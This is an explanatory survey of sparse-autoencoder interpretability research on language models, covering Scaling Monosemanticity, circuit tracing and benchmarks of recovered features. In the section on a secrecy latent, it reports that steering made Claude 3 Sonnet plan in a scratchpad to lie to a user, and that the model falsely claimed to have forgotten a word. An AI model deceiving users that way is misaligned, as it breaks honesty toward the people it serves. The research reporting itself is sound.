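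In practice nobody knows the number of features, and Gao and colleagues typically allowed dozens of active latents per token. The theorem also requires that no two feature directions have a positive dot product. At most 2n directions can satisfy this in n dimensions, so in 4,096 dimensions the guarantee covers at most 8,192 features.

When features are less sparse, an SAE may estimate their values incorrectly even if it has the correct directions. Cui and colleagues give an example with three features in two dimensions, where the second and third point in opposite directions. The true values are 0.5, 1 and 0.8, but an SAE with the correct directions estimates them as 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature appears weaker than the first. This error comes from interference between features. It resembles the shrinkage caused by the L1 penalty, but removing the penalty doesn't fix it.

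Tang and colleagues used artificial data to test SAEs between these extremes. They stored 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions, with each feature active on about 1% of inputs, and trained SAEs with 16,000 latents. They counted a feature as found if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with its true direction. TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs each found about 84% of the features, while ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs found none. The best matches from the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had average similarities of 0.21 and 0.24 respectively, compared with about 0.15 for 16,000 random directions. This failure may have more to do with the training settings than with the activation functions, since Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty did recover known features.

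The 84% also needs some caution, because the test had only 1.3 features per dimension, far fewer than the theory of superposition allows, and the score doesn't penalize latents that match no feature. An SAE with 16,000 latents could find all 1,000 features and still have 15,000 latents that match none of them. Tang and colleagues raised the TopK SAE's score from 85% to 88% by tying some latents to known feature directions, but in a language model those directions aren't known in advance.

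Shi and colleagues point out that the negative theorems concern particular models, so they don't show that every trained SAE fails. The positive theorems apply to a language model only if its activations meet the theorems' conditions, and finding a latent that is easy to describe isn't evidence that they do.

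## Millions of features from one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues found the Arabic script latent in a transformer with only one layer. Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic tried sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized commercial model at the time, released in March 2024. They wanted to know whether the method would still find interpretable directions in a model that people actually used. Anthropic has not disclosed the model's size or the number of dimensions in its residual stream.

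### Three dictionaries

The SAEs take their input from the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer has neurons, so training takes less compute, and using it avoids some cross-layer superposition. Templeton and colleagues also expected the middle of the model to contain its more abstract features.

They used ReLU latents with an L1 penalty. Instead of fixing the length of each direction at 1, they multiplied each latent's value by the length of its direction in the penalty:

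$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \|d_i\|$$

This serves the same purpose as the fixed length. The training text resembled part of Sonnet's own training data, but it included no images and none of the human-assistant conversations that Anthropic had used to fine-tune the model.

| Latents | Dead | Live |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
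| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

A latent counted as dead if it was inactive on all 10 million sampled tokens, so a working latent for something rarer could also count as dead. In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activation vectors. The paper doesn't report how much worse Sonnet predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real vector, a test Gao and colleagues ran on GPT-4.

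One layer of a large model could plausibly hold 12 million feature directions. With $N$ = 12 million features and $k$ = 300 active at once, $k \log(N/k)$ is about 3,200, and compressed sensing would need some multiple of that many dimensions. But the researchers chose the number of latents themselves, so 12 million is not a count of Sonnet's features.

Training compute grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, so with fixed compute, a larger dictionary gets fewer steps. To find the best balance, Templeton and colleagues compared the losses from many combinations of the two. The lowest loss they could reach fell roughly as a power law in compute. The best number of latents and the best number of steps also grew as power laws, with the number of latents growing somewhat faster. They used these scaling laws to decide how long to train the largest dictionary,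 and extrapolated a similar trend to choose its learning rate.

This procedure minimises the SAE's loss, which is only a proxy for interpretability. Dictionaries with a low loss tended to be easier to interpret, but the researchers had little confidence that theirs was the best loss to use. Even with this procedure, about two thirds of the features in the largest dictionary were dead.

### The Golden Gate Bridge

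The best-known latent comes from the largest dictionary and responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all of its strongest activations occur on references to the bridge. Weaker activations also occur on references to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere.

To measure this, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 pieces of text on which the latent was active. Ratings ran from 0, for text unrelated to the bridge, to 3, for text the description fits cleanly. The ratings were consistently high where the latent was strongly active. They fell as the activation weakened, as they had in the one-layer model.

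The fall could have several causes. A feature's strength might reflect Sonnet's confidence that the bridge is relevant, or how central the bridge is to the text. The dictionary might not fully separate the bridge from its neighbours, other features might interfere, or "Golden Gate Bridge" might be a slightly wrong description. The ratings can't show which of these causes apply. The researchers are not very worried about very weak activations, because the strong ones have most of the effect on the output.

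High ratings mean only that the bridge is usually present when the latent is active. It is harder to test whether the latent is active whenever the bridge is present, because that requires an unbiased sample of texts about the bridge. As a basic check, the researchers took the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses. In every language, this latent had a higher average activation than any other.

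The bridge latent also responds to photographs of the bridge. Some latents respond to almost any image, so the researchers excluded those that were active on a picture of the singer Taylor Swift. Of the rest, the bridge latent responded most strongly to a picture of the bridge. The researchers had trained the SAE only on text, so it can't have learned to connect the photograph with the words. Sonnet itself must produce activation vectors for both that point partly in the same direction.

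A single mention of the bridge activates several latents. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five strongest respond to:

- the Golden Gate Bridge
- the word "bridge" in several languages
- phrases containing "Golden Gate"
- the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges
- famous landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square

### Turning the bridge up

A latent can follow the bridge perfectly even if the rest of the model makes no use of it. To test its effect, Templeton and colleagues steered the model by fixing the latent at a chosen value. If latent i has value $z_i$ and they want it to have value $z'$, the new activation vector is

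$$h' = h + (z' - z_i)\, d_i$$

They make this change at every token and let the later layers run as usual. Everything the SAE does not reconstruct stays in the vector, so the vector changes along only one direction.

When the researchers set the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its highest observed value, Sonnet described itself as the bridge. The steered model became known as Golden Gate Claude, and Willison (2025) still remembered it fondly a year later in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. When the researchers set a more general latent, for transport infrastructure, to five times its maximum, the model mentioned a bridge.

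Such extreme values were usually necessary. Most experiments used between −10 and 10 times the maximum, and values around 100 times the maximum typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated forever. The researchers suspect that a normal mention of the bridge activates many related latents together, so one latent has to be far stronger to have the same effect alone. Steering therefore shows how the later layers respond to a larger activation along this direction than ever occurs in normal use.

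A simpler way to get a steering direction is to take one or two texts that involve a concept and one or two that don't, and subtract the second group's average activation vector from the first's. The researchers compared this method with steering by latents on seven concepts for which they already knew a latent worked, which somewhat favored the latents. The simple direction worked about as well for two, gender bias and agreement, and failed for the other five. The researchers accept that the simple method might match or beat the latents with more examples.

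### Errors in code

Code makes it easier to check whether a description of a latent is right. One latent in the smallest dictionary was active on a Python function that should have added two variables, `left` and `right`, but misspelled the second as `rihgt`. It was active on the same typo in C and Scheme, but not in an English sentence about street directions. It was also active on typo-free code that divided by zero, added text to a number or wrote to an invalid memory address. Templeton and colleagues concluded that it represents a broad range of programming errors, though probably not all of them.

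Steering this latent changed the output in both directions:

- With correct code and the latent at three times its maximum, Sonnet produced an error message instead of the sum.
- With the misspelled code and the latent at minus five times its maximum, Sonnet gave the answer the code would have produced without the bug.
- When the misspelled code ended with a prompt for another line, the same negative value made Sonnet rewrite the function correctly.

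The last result depended on the exact wording of the prompt. The ReLU also prevents the latent from going negative on its own, so the second and third experiments push the activation vector to places it may never reach in normal use.

Another latent was active on the names of functions that perform addition. It was also active on the name of a function that called an addition function, but not on the name of one that called a multiplication function. The researchers gave Sonnet a function that multiplies 1 by 2 and set the latent to five times its maximum. Sonnet answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum. The Golden Gate result could come from a direction that merely makes words about the bridge more likely, but a similar explanation is poor here because 3 is the right answer only if the model adds these particular numbers.

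### Latents on the way to an answer

Removing a latent that is already active avoids the problem of unnatural strength. Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The answer is Sacramento, and the model's next most likely single-token capital was Albany. They set each active latent to zero, one token at a time, and measured how much this reduced Sacramento's lead over Albany.

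This takes a separate run of the model for every latent at every token. A cheaper estimate, called attribution, uses the gradient. If $s$ is the score that the model gives a token, the estimated effect of latent i is

$$z_i \left\langle d_i, \nabla_h \big(s_{\text{Sacramento}} - s_{\text{Albany}}\big) \right\rangle$$

The gradient points in the direction that increases Sacramento's lead fastest, so a latent scores highly if it is strongly active and its direction lies close to the gradient. Across this prompt and one other, these estimates correlated with the measured effects at about 0.8, while the latents' activations alone correlated with them at only 0.12.

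The five latents with the largest effects responded to Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The prompt doesn't name the team, the city or the state, so Sonnet must have supplied them. Someone who looked only at the most active latents would probably have missed the Lakers and California latents, which ranked 70th and 97th by activation.

To check whether these latents matter for any question about Bryant, the researchers used a prompt about his team's biggest rival, for which the answer begins with "Boston". The Bryant and Lakers latents again had the largest effects, while those for California and Los Angeles had little effect. This is what we would expect if Sonnet uses each latent for the step it seems to represent.

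The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the important latents were related only to the input or the output, with no visible step in between. They suspect that the steps happened in earlier or later layers, which these SAEs didn't cover.

### Ordinary latents and neurons

The researchers chose most of these examples because they were easy to explain. To judge more typical latents, Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random ones with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote a description of each and used it to predict activity on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the latents. Random latents also scored higher than neurons from the preceding layer on the four-point rating scale. The researchers got the same impression when they read 50 of each by hand.

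The researchers tested whether the SAE had only rediscovered neurons, which it could have done because every earlier MLP layer adds its output to the residual stream. They compared the activity of a random sample of latents from the smallest dictionary with that of every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3.

The latents are easier to interpret than neurons and are not copies of them. Neither result requires superposition, though, because feature directions can be perpendicular to one another and still not align with individual neurons.

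### A latent for secrecy

Anthropic is interested in these latents partly for safety reasons. The dictionaries contain latents for deception, flattery, biological weapons, scam emails and attempts to seize power. One latent responds to secrecy and discretion. When researchers set this latent to five times its maximum activation, Sonnet used a scratchpad, a space for writing out its reasoning, to plan how to lie to the user and keep a secret.

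In another experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet to forget a word. Sonnet answered that it had, although a transformer can't delete a word from its input. A latent for inner conflict was active just before the answer. Setting this latent to twice its maximum activation made Sonnet reveal the word and explain that it can't forget. Steering with a latent for openness and honesty also led to a truthful answer. Templeton and colleagues point out that nobody would have thought in advance to look for a direction for inner conflict.

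"Scaling Monosemanticity" warns against reading much into latents for concepts such as deception and hatred. A latent for lying does not show that a model can lie, much less that it does. Sonnet's training text must have contained many stories of betrayal, so it would be odd if the model had no representation of deception. Steering also does not show how Sonnet behaves without it. Steering with latents for hatred could make Sonnet write racist abuse, but only by overriding its training against doing so.

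Latents that are active without steering are just as easy to misread. When the researchers asked Sonnet questions such as "How do you feel?", the active latents included ones for ghosts, for people trapped in confined spaces and for AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. Sonnet may need to represent emotion even to say that it has none. The researchers say that the study does not show that these latents are useful for safety, and that when the latents become active matters more than the fact that they exist.

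### Neighbourhoods

Nearby directions in the dictionaries tend to have related meanings. By cosine similarity, the latents closest to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge include those for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco. Latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite National Park are further away, and those for tourist destinations such as the Isle of Skye are further still. A latent for immunology has separate clusters around it for weakened immune systems, particular diseases, vaccines and, at some distance, legal immunity.

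When related features cluster like this, their interference can add up instead of cancelling, because a text about San Francisco may well activate several neighbours of the Golden Gate Bridge feature at once. It is unclear how much of the clustering comes from Sonnet itself, because an SAE can also split one feature into several neighbouring latents.

### One latent becomes eleven

The smallest dictionary has one latent for San Francisco, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven, each for something more specific. Bricken and colleagues had seen the same thing in their one-layer model and called it feature splitting. Larger dictionaries also cover new subjects. The two larger ones, for example, have a group of latents for earthquakes that has no counterpart near the San Francisco latent in the smallest.

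The SAE's loss gives one reason for splitting. Suppose that texts about San Francisco produce the vector (1, 0.3) if they concern tourism and (1, −0.3) if they concern housing. With λ = 0.1, and leaving out the slight shrinkage of the values, an SAE has three options:

| Latents | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for San Francisco, along (1, 0) | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| One for San Francisco, plus one each for tourism and housing, along (0, 1) and (0, −1) | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
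| One for San Francisco tourism and one for San Francisco housing | 0 | 0.104 | 0.104 |

A small dictionary has room only for the first option. With more latents available, the third option has the lowest loss, even if the model stores the city and the subject separately. The general latent for San Francisco then disappears, and the two latents that replace it have a cosine similarity of 0.83.

### Which concepts get a latent

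Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary.

To test for a concept, they give the model a short phrase that names it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and record the five most active latents on the last token. Sonnet then describes each latent based on the texts that activate it, and a person decides whether any description singles out the concept. A description that mentions only physicists of the mid-20th century would fail, but adding "especially Richard Feynman" would be just enough to pass.

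To see what determines whether a concept gets a latent, *Scaling Monosemanticity* tested 100 to 200 examples each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. It used single-word names with few other common meanings, and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the training data. Elements whose names appeared often almost always had a latent, and those whose names were rare usually didn't.

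The threshold was similar in all four categories and depended on the size of the dictionary. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. After the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

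They speculate that this is related to Zipf's law, under which the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i. If a dictionary's m live latents covered the m most common concepts, the rarest of those concepts would have a frequency proportional to 1/m, as observed. Real dictionaries don't follow this pattern exactly, because they can have several latents for one concept, such as eleven for San Francisco.

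If the rule holds, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to represent a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, roughly 80 times as many as the largest dictionary has. The researchers also expect the amount of training data to grow in proportion to the number of latents. Training compute depends on the product of the two, so it would rise about 7,000-fold.

The missing boroughs show that the dictionary is incomplete, but not that Sonnet has a separate direction for each one. Sonnet could instead represent a rare concept as a combination of common ones. In Templeton and colleagues' example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The test also doesn't show whether a concept has to be common in Sonnet's training data or only in the SAE's, because the two datasets were so similar.

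### What the researchers were unsure about

Some of the limitations that Templeton and colleagues list would be easy to fix, such as the lack of images and conversations in the training data. More fundamentally, they had no correct answer to compare the dictionary with, so they could study how to lower the loss without knowing whether a lower loss brought them closer to Sonnet's features. When they tried a different penalty to reduce shrinkage, the standard measures improved but the latents became harder to interpret, and they don't know why.

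"Scaling Monosemanticity" gives no estimate of how many features Sonnet has, but says the total is quite likely orders of magnitude larger than the number found. With existing methods, finding all of them in every layer would take much more compute than training Sonnet did.

Reading the residual stream also doesn't help with features that the model completes in later layers. The researchers expected further problems from features spread over several attention heads, and expected interference weights to make circuits harder to trace. They found superposition a useful working theory but said it still "isn't that tested", and they thought it plausible that some features take up more than one dimension.

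### From one layer to a whole computation

An SAE finds directions in a layer but doesn't show how the model computed them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders to study that computation. Each transcoder predicts the output of a single MLP layer, so a feature that builds up over several layers still appears as a chain of similar latents.

Anthropic's next large study replaced these chains with single latents. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $y^{(\ell)}$ is the output of the MLP in layer ℓ, the reconstruction is

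$$\hat{y}^{(\ell)} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} \sum_i z_i^{(\ell')} d_i^{(\ell' \to \ell)}$$

so a latent has a separate direction for each layer it writes to.

The largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, another commercial model from 2024, had 30 million latents across all layers. On average, 235 were active per token, and the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. This error isn't directly comparable with the 65% of variance explained in Sonnet, because the transcoder reconstructs the outputs of the MLP layers, not the residual stream. A smaller version, for an 18-layer research model, had 10 million latents and an error of 11.5%. When its latents replaced every MLP in that model, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or that were very easy for it.

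To follow a computation more exactly, Ameisen and colleagues study one prompt at a time. They add the reconstruction errors back in, and hold the attention patterns and a rescaling step called normalisation at the values they had on that prompt. The input to each latent is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier latents, tokens and errors. If the connection from latent s to latent t has strength $w_{s \to t}$, the contribution is

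$$A_{s \to t} = z_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows leading from the prompt to the output. The full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers keep only the most influential parts. The pruned graph typically has a tenth of the nodes and explains about 20% less of the behaviour.

One prompt contained the name of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, followed by "(N". The model completed the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, three paths start from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each goes through latents that promote the word's first letter, and they meet at latents that promote "DAG". For 36 + 59, some latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku compute the approximate size of the sum, while others compute its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9.

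*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used the method to study nine kinds of behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one case, according to Willison, the same prompt in three languages activated similar circuits, which fits with the multilingual latents in Sonnet. In another, described in the post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the model chose the last word of a rhyming line before writing the rest of the line.

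A graph describes the replacement model, and the original model might reach the same output differently. To check, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed latents in the original model and measured the effects on others. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted. In a broader comparison, interventions changed the two models in similar directions after one layer, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

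Merging a chain into one latent can also hide part of the mechanism. When the 18-layer model had to complete "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", ordinary transcoders showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer version moved all the Copenhagen latents to the first layer, so this interaction disappeared from the graph. If the model does strengthen these latents across layers, the simpler graph misrepresents how it completes the analogy.

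Other graphs omit the most important step. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph linked the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but didn't show why the model chose it. That choice depends on where the model attends, which the method holds fixed. When a request for malware was written in scrambled spelling, almost every node over the scrambled words was a reconstruction error, so the researchers couldn't trace what led the model to refuse.

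Splitting appeared again in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during", and found no latent that was active on all twelve. The larger the dictionary, the fewer of these prompts each latent tended to cover. They therefore group related latents by hand. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate the grouping, but does not settle how general a group should be.

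Interference weights also caused the trouble the Sonnet researchers had expected. The connections between latents across all prompts were mostly hard to interpret. They became much clearer when Ameisen and colleagues kept only latents active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems. This works for arithmetic because the researchers could list every problem of that type, which nobody can do for most uses of language.

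Outsiders can't repeat these experiments on Sonnet or Haiku because Anthropic hasn't released the weights of either model. They can use the method on open models with the software from Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* lists ready-made cross-layer transcoders for Meta's small Llama 3.2 1B model and one of Google's Gemma models.

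## Whether the recovered directions are the model's own

Templeton and colleagues had no correct answer to compare their dictionaries with, so they couldn't confirm that Sonnet itself stores a feature along each latent's direction. To work around this problem, some researchers create artificial activation vectors with known feature directions. Others freeze part of an SAE during training, train the same SAE twice, or compare SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks.

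### Hiding 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built activation vectors from 3,200 features, each with a random direction in 100 dimensions. Each feature was active on 0.625% of inputs, independently of the others, so about 20 were active at a time. They trained four types of SAE on these vectors, all with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents to match the data.

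The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained roughly 70% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features from the same data.

A rough calculation shows how an SAE can explain so much with the wrong directions. Suppose its dictionary contains 3,200 new random directions, unrelated to the true ones, and it rebuilds each activation vector from the k directions closest to it. If these have an average cosine similarity of c with the vector and are otherwise unrelated to each other, their sum, suitably scaled, explains a fraction

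$$\frac{kc^2}{1 + (k-1)c^2}$$

of the vector's squared length. The 20 closest of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions have an average similarity of about 0.28, which gives 63%. That is almost as much as the trained SAEs explained.

The true directions also have only a limited advantage here. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, reading a feature along its own direction typically picks up interference of $\sqrt{20/100}$, or 0.45. If an SAE with the correct dictionary kept the 20 highest of these readings, only about a third would belong to active features.

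The TopK result shows that the activation vectors contained enough information to find the directions, but an SAE could reach a fairly low reconstruction error without finding them. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK succeeded because its strict limit of 20 active latents on every input leaves training fewer ways to reduce the error with wrong directions. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

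TopK did much worse when some features were more common than others. Korznikov and colleagues let the frequencies range from about 1 in 16 inputs to 1 in 300,000, still with about 20 features active on average. All four SAE types explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The most common 43% of features accounted for almost 99% of all activity, so an SAE gains very little from learning the rest.

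### Larger tests with known features

Features in language are not independent, and many form hierarchies. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) therefore provides a more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Most of its features belong to trees, in which a feature can be active only if its more general parent is. Some features tend to occur together, and a few are far more common than the rest.

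The researchers gave the SAEs only 4,096 latents because a language model probably has more features than any SAE trained on it has latents. Of the five types they trained, Matryoshka SAEs matched the true directions best. They also scored how well each latent detected its closest feature, using F1, which combines the share of the latent's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it detects. The best SAEs reached about 0.88. Logistic regression, a linear classifier trained on correct labels, averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features.

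Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, explained the most variance but recovered the features' directions poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso stored the same features in fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained even more variance but matched the features less well. The formula above suggests that this happens because random directions lie closer to any given vector in fewer dimensions, so an SAE that searches more thoroughly can rebuild the vector better from the wrong directions.

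The difficulty of these tests varies greatly. Compressed sensing needs a number of dimensions of order $k \log(N/k)$, and Korznikov and colleagues' test has barely that many, before multiplying by any constant:

| Test | Dimensions | Features | Active at once | k log(N/k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 768 | 1,000 | about 10 | 46 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 768 | 16,384 | 34 | 210 |
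| Korznikov and colleagues | 100 | 3,200 | 20 | 102 |

BatchTopK found about 84% of the features in the easiest of these tests and almost none in the hardest. Nobody knows which test is closest to a real language model, because that depends on the model's number of features, which is unknown.

The rankings also differ. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own SAEs on SynthSAEBench, TopK came first and Matryoshka last. The two groups used different training settings and similarity measures, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't include TopK, so neither ranking is a good basis for choosing a type of SAE.

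In all these tests, the features are directions and their values add. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the failures come from the SAEs and how people train them, not from the linear representation hypothesis. Real models could be even harder for SAEs, in ways nobody has thought to simulate.

### SAEs with random parts

To test SAEs on real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained them on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 2,304 dimensions. They compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions. In the first, the decoder directions were fixed at random values. In the second, each decoder direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the third, the encoder's readout vectors were fixed at random values. If the usual tests measure whether an SAE has learned the model's features, the fully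 trained version should score much higher than the restricted ones.

On automated interpretability, for example, the version with directions near their random start scored 0.87, close to the fully trained version's 0.90. In this form of the test, GPT-4o-mini uses a latent's description to guess which of 100 passages activate the latent. Half of them do, so random guessing would score 0.5.

These are the other results for BatchTopK:

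| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random readout vectors | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the most relevant latent, for instance to identify the language of a text. For the editing score, researchers replace some latent values for one city with those for another, for example "Paris" with "Tokyo", to make the model output that Paris is in Japan but that its people still speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

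The random directions in the table followed the overall spread of real activations. Directions drawn uniformly instead explained 43% of the variance, close to the 41% that the formula for random dictionaries predicts at this size.

These results are strong evidence against treating a high interpretability score as proof that an SAE has found the model's features. But they don't show that random SAEs are as good as trained ones.

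A latent can learn a lot while staying close to its random starting direction. If it starts at r and moves to 0.8r + 0.6w, where w is a feature direction, it has a similarity of 0.8 with r and 0.6 with w. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a given feature has essentially no chance of having a similarity of at least 0.8 with any latent's starting direction, but every latent can still move much closer to some feature than chance would put it.

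The versions with restricted directions still learn their readout vectors freely, and the readout vectors determine when a latent is active. Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when latents are active, so the version with random readout vectors is the better control for both. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability. Annotators also found patterns in the top examples for random directions in BERT, which makes it less surprising that some of these latents scored that high.

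The editing scores need a different baseline. An edit that changed nothing would score 0 for the intended change and 1 for leaving everything else alone, which averages to 0.5. The SAE with random directions scored only slightly above this. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, every version, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.48 and 0.54, so we can learn little about the SAEs from those experiments.

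The headline numbers also understate how often the fully trained SAEs did better. With three training runs each, their advantage was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment of SAEs. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new type of SAE also train the three restricted versions.

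A related control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. According to Korznikov and colleagues, Heap and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs produce interpretable latents even for transformers with random weights. The activation vectors of such a transformer still depend on the words it receives, so a latent may accurately detect a particular word. The network has preserved this feature of the text but can't have learned it, because it was never trained.

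### Testing the tests

Chanin (2026) checked in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* whether standard SAE scores rise with dictionary quality. He used SynthSAEBench, where he could compare 35 trained SAEs with the correct answer. He also built a perfect SAE from the first 4,096 true directions, with the correct value for every feature.

One popular test measures how well an SAE can remove a misleading association from a classifier, such as one between being a doctor and being male. The perfect SAE scored lower on this test than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Another test checks whether removing a few latents damages a classifier for one profession without harming classifiers for others. On Gemma-2-2B, scores on this second test fell during training when it removed 50 or more latents. Chanin recommends avoiding both tests.

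Probing did better, as its scores generally rose with the similarity between the learned and true directions (rank correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.87, depending on the task and the number of latents). But its scores stopped separating SAEs long before the learned directions matched the true ones. With 16 latents per classifier, almost every SAE was more than 99% accurate at detecting single features, although the average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The one-latent version was also noisy. Chanin estimates that single-run scores must differ by about 0.035 to be meaningful, so the gap between 0.72 and 0.69 in the previous table could be chance.

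A newer version with 113 datasets instead of five was the most reliable of the tests he examined, but it still had trouble distinguishing SAEs of the same type with slightly different settings.

### Board games and a sentence about Mary

Another approach is to use real models on tasks where people already know what the model has to represent. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two small transformers, one trained on lists of chess moves and the other on lists of Othello moves. The models never receive a picture of the board, but earlier work had shown that linear probes can read the position from their activations, so the researchers knew the information was there.

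In chess, there are 768 combinations of a piece and a square, such as "a white knight is on f3", while the model's residual stream has only 512 dimensions. Karvonen and colleagues scored SAEs in two ways:

- Coverage takes each property, finds the latent that detects it best, and averages the F1 scores of these latents.
- Board reconstruction first picks out latents that are right at least 95% of the time when they are active. It then uses only those latents to rebuild the positions in 1,000 new games.

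Their SAEs learned latents for particular pieces on particular squares, and one latent responded to a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board. These are harder to explain as traces of the input than a latent for a single word. A latent that only detected the move "Nf3" would wrongly indicate a knight on f3 after the knight moved away or the opponent captured it. But the test counts only the properties on the researchers' list, so an SAE could lose points because the model represents the board using other properties.

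*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) uses a task in which GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier research had identified which parts of the model produce this answer and what information they need: the two names and the order in which they first appear.

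The researchers knew these properties for every sentence, so they could use them as labels to build a supervised dictionary. They then tried to change one property at a time by swapping a few of a dictionary's items in or out of the activation vector. For comparison, they replaced the whole vector with one from a sentence where that property was different. They counted how many items they had to swap and measured how much of the vector changed, since anyone can control a model by replacing the whole vector.

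SAEs found interpretable latents for the task but gave less control than the supervised dictionary. An SAE trained only on sentences of this kind needed fewer swaps than one trained on general text. The SAEs trained on this task tended to miss a property when another had a slightly larger effect on the activation vector, and sometimes used many latents for a property with only two values.

The supervised dictionary gives some evidence for superposition that doesn't depend on SAEs. Makelov and colleagues report that they can use its directions to rebuild the activations and edit one property at a time, even though the directions overlap. But the dictionary covers only a few properties of one kind of sentence.

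### Different runs and different sizes

If an SAE finds the model's own features, training it again from a different random start should produce mostly the same latents. Chanin reports that Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only about 30% of the latents were shared between such runs.

The other 70% of latents could still be genuine. Suppose the model has 3.3 times as many features as the SAE has latents, all equally useful for reconstruction, and each run finds a random selection of them. Two runs would then share about 30% of their latents, even though every latent was correct. But Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs had as many latents as there were features, and most of the latents still learned the wrong directions, so there is also a real possibility that the unshared latents are arbitrary.

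Merging the dictionaries from many runs could help tell these explanations apart. If each run finds a random 30% of a fixed set, ten runs together will contain 97% of it, and later runs will add almost nothing. If the unshared latents are arbitrary, the merged dictionary will keep growing. Arora and colleagues saw the first pattern in word vectors, where merging several runs still produced only about 2,000 directions.

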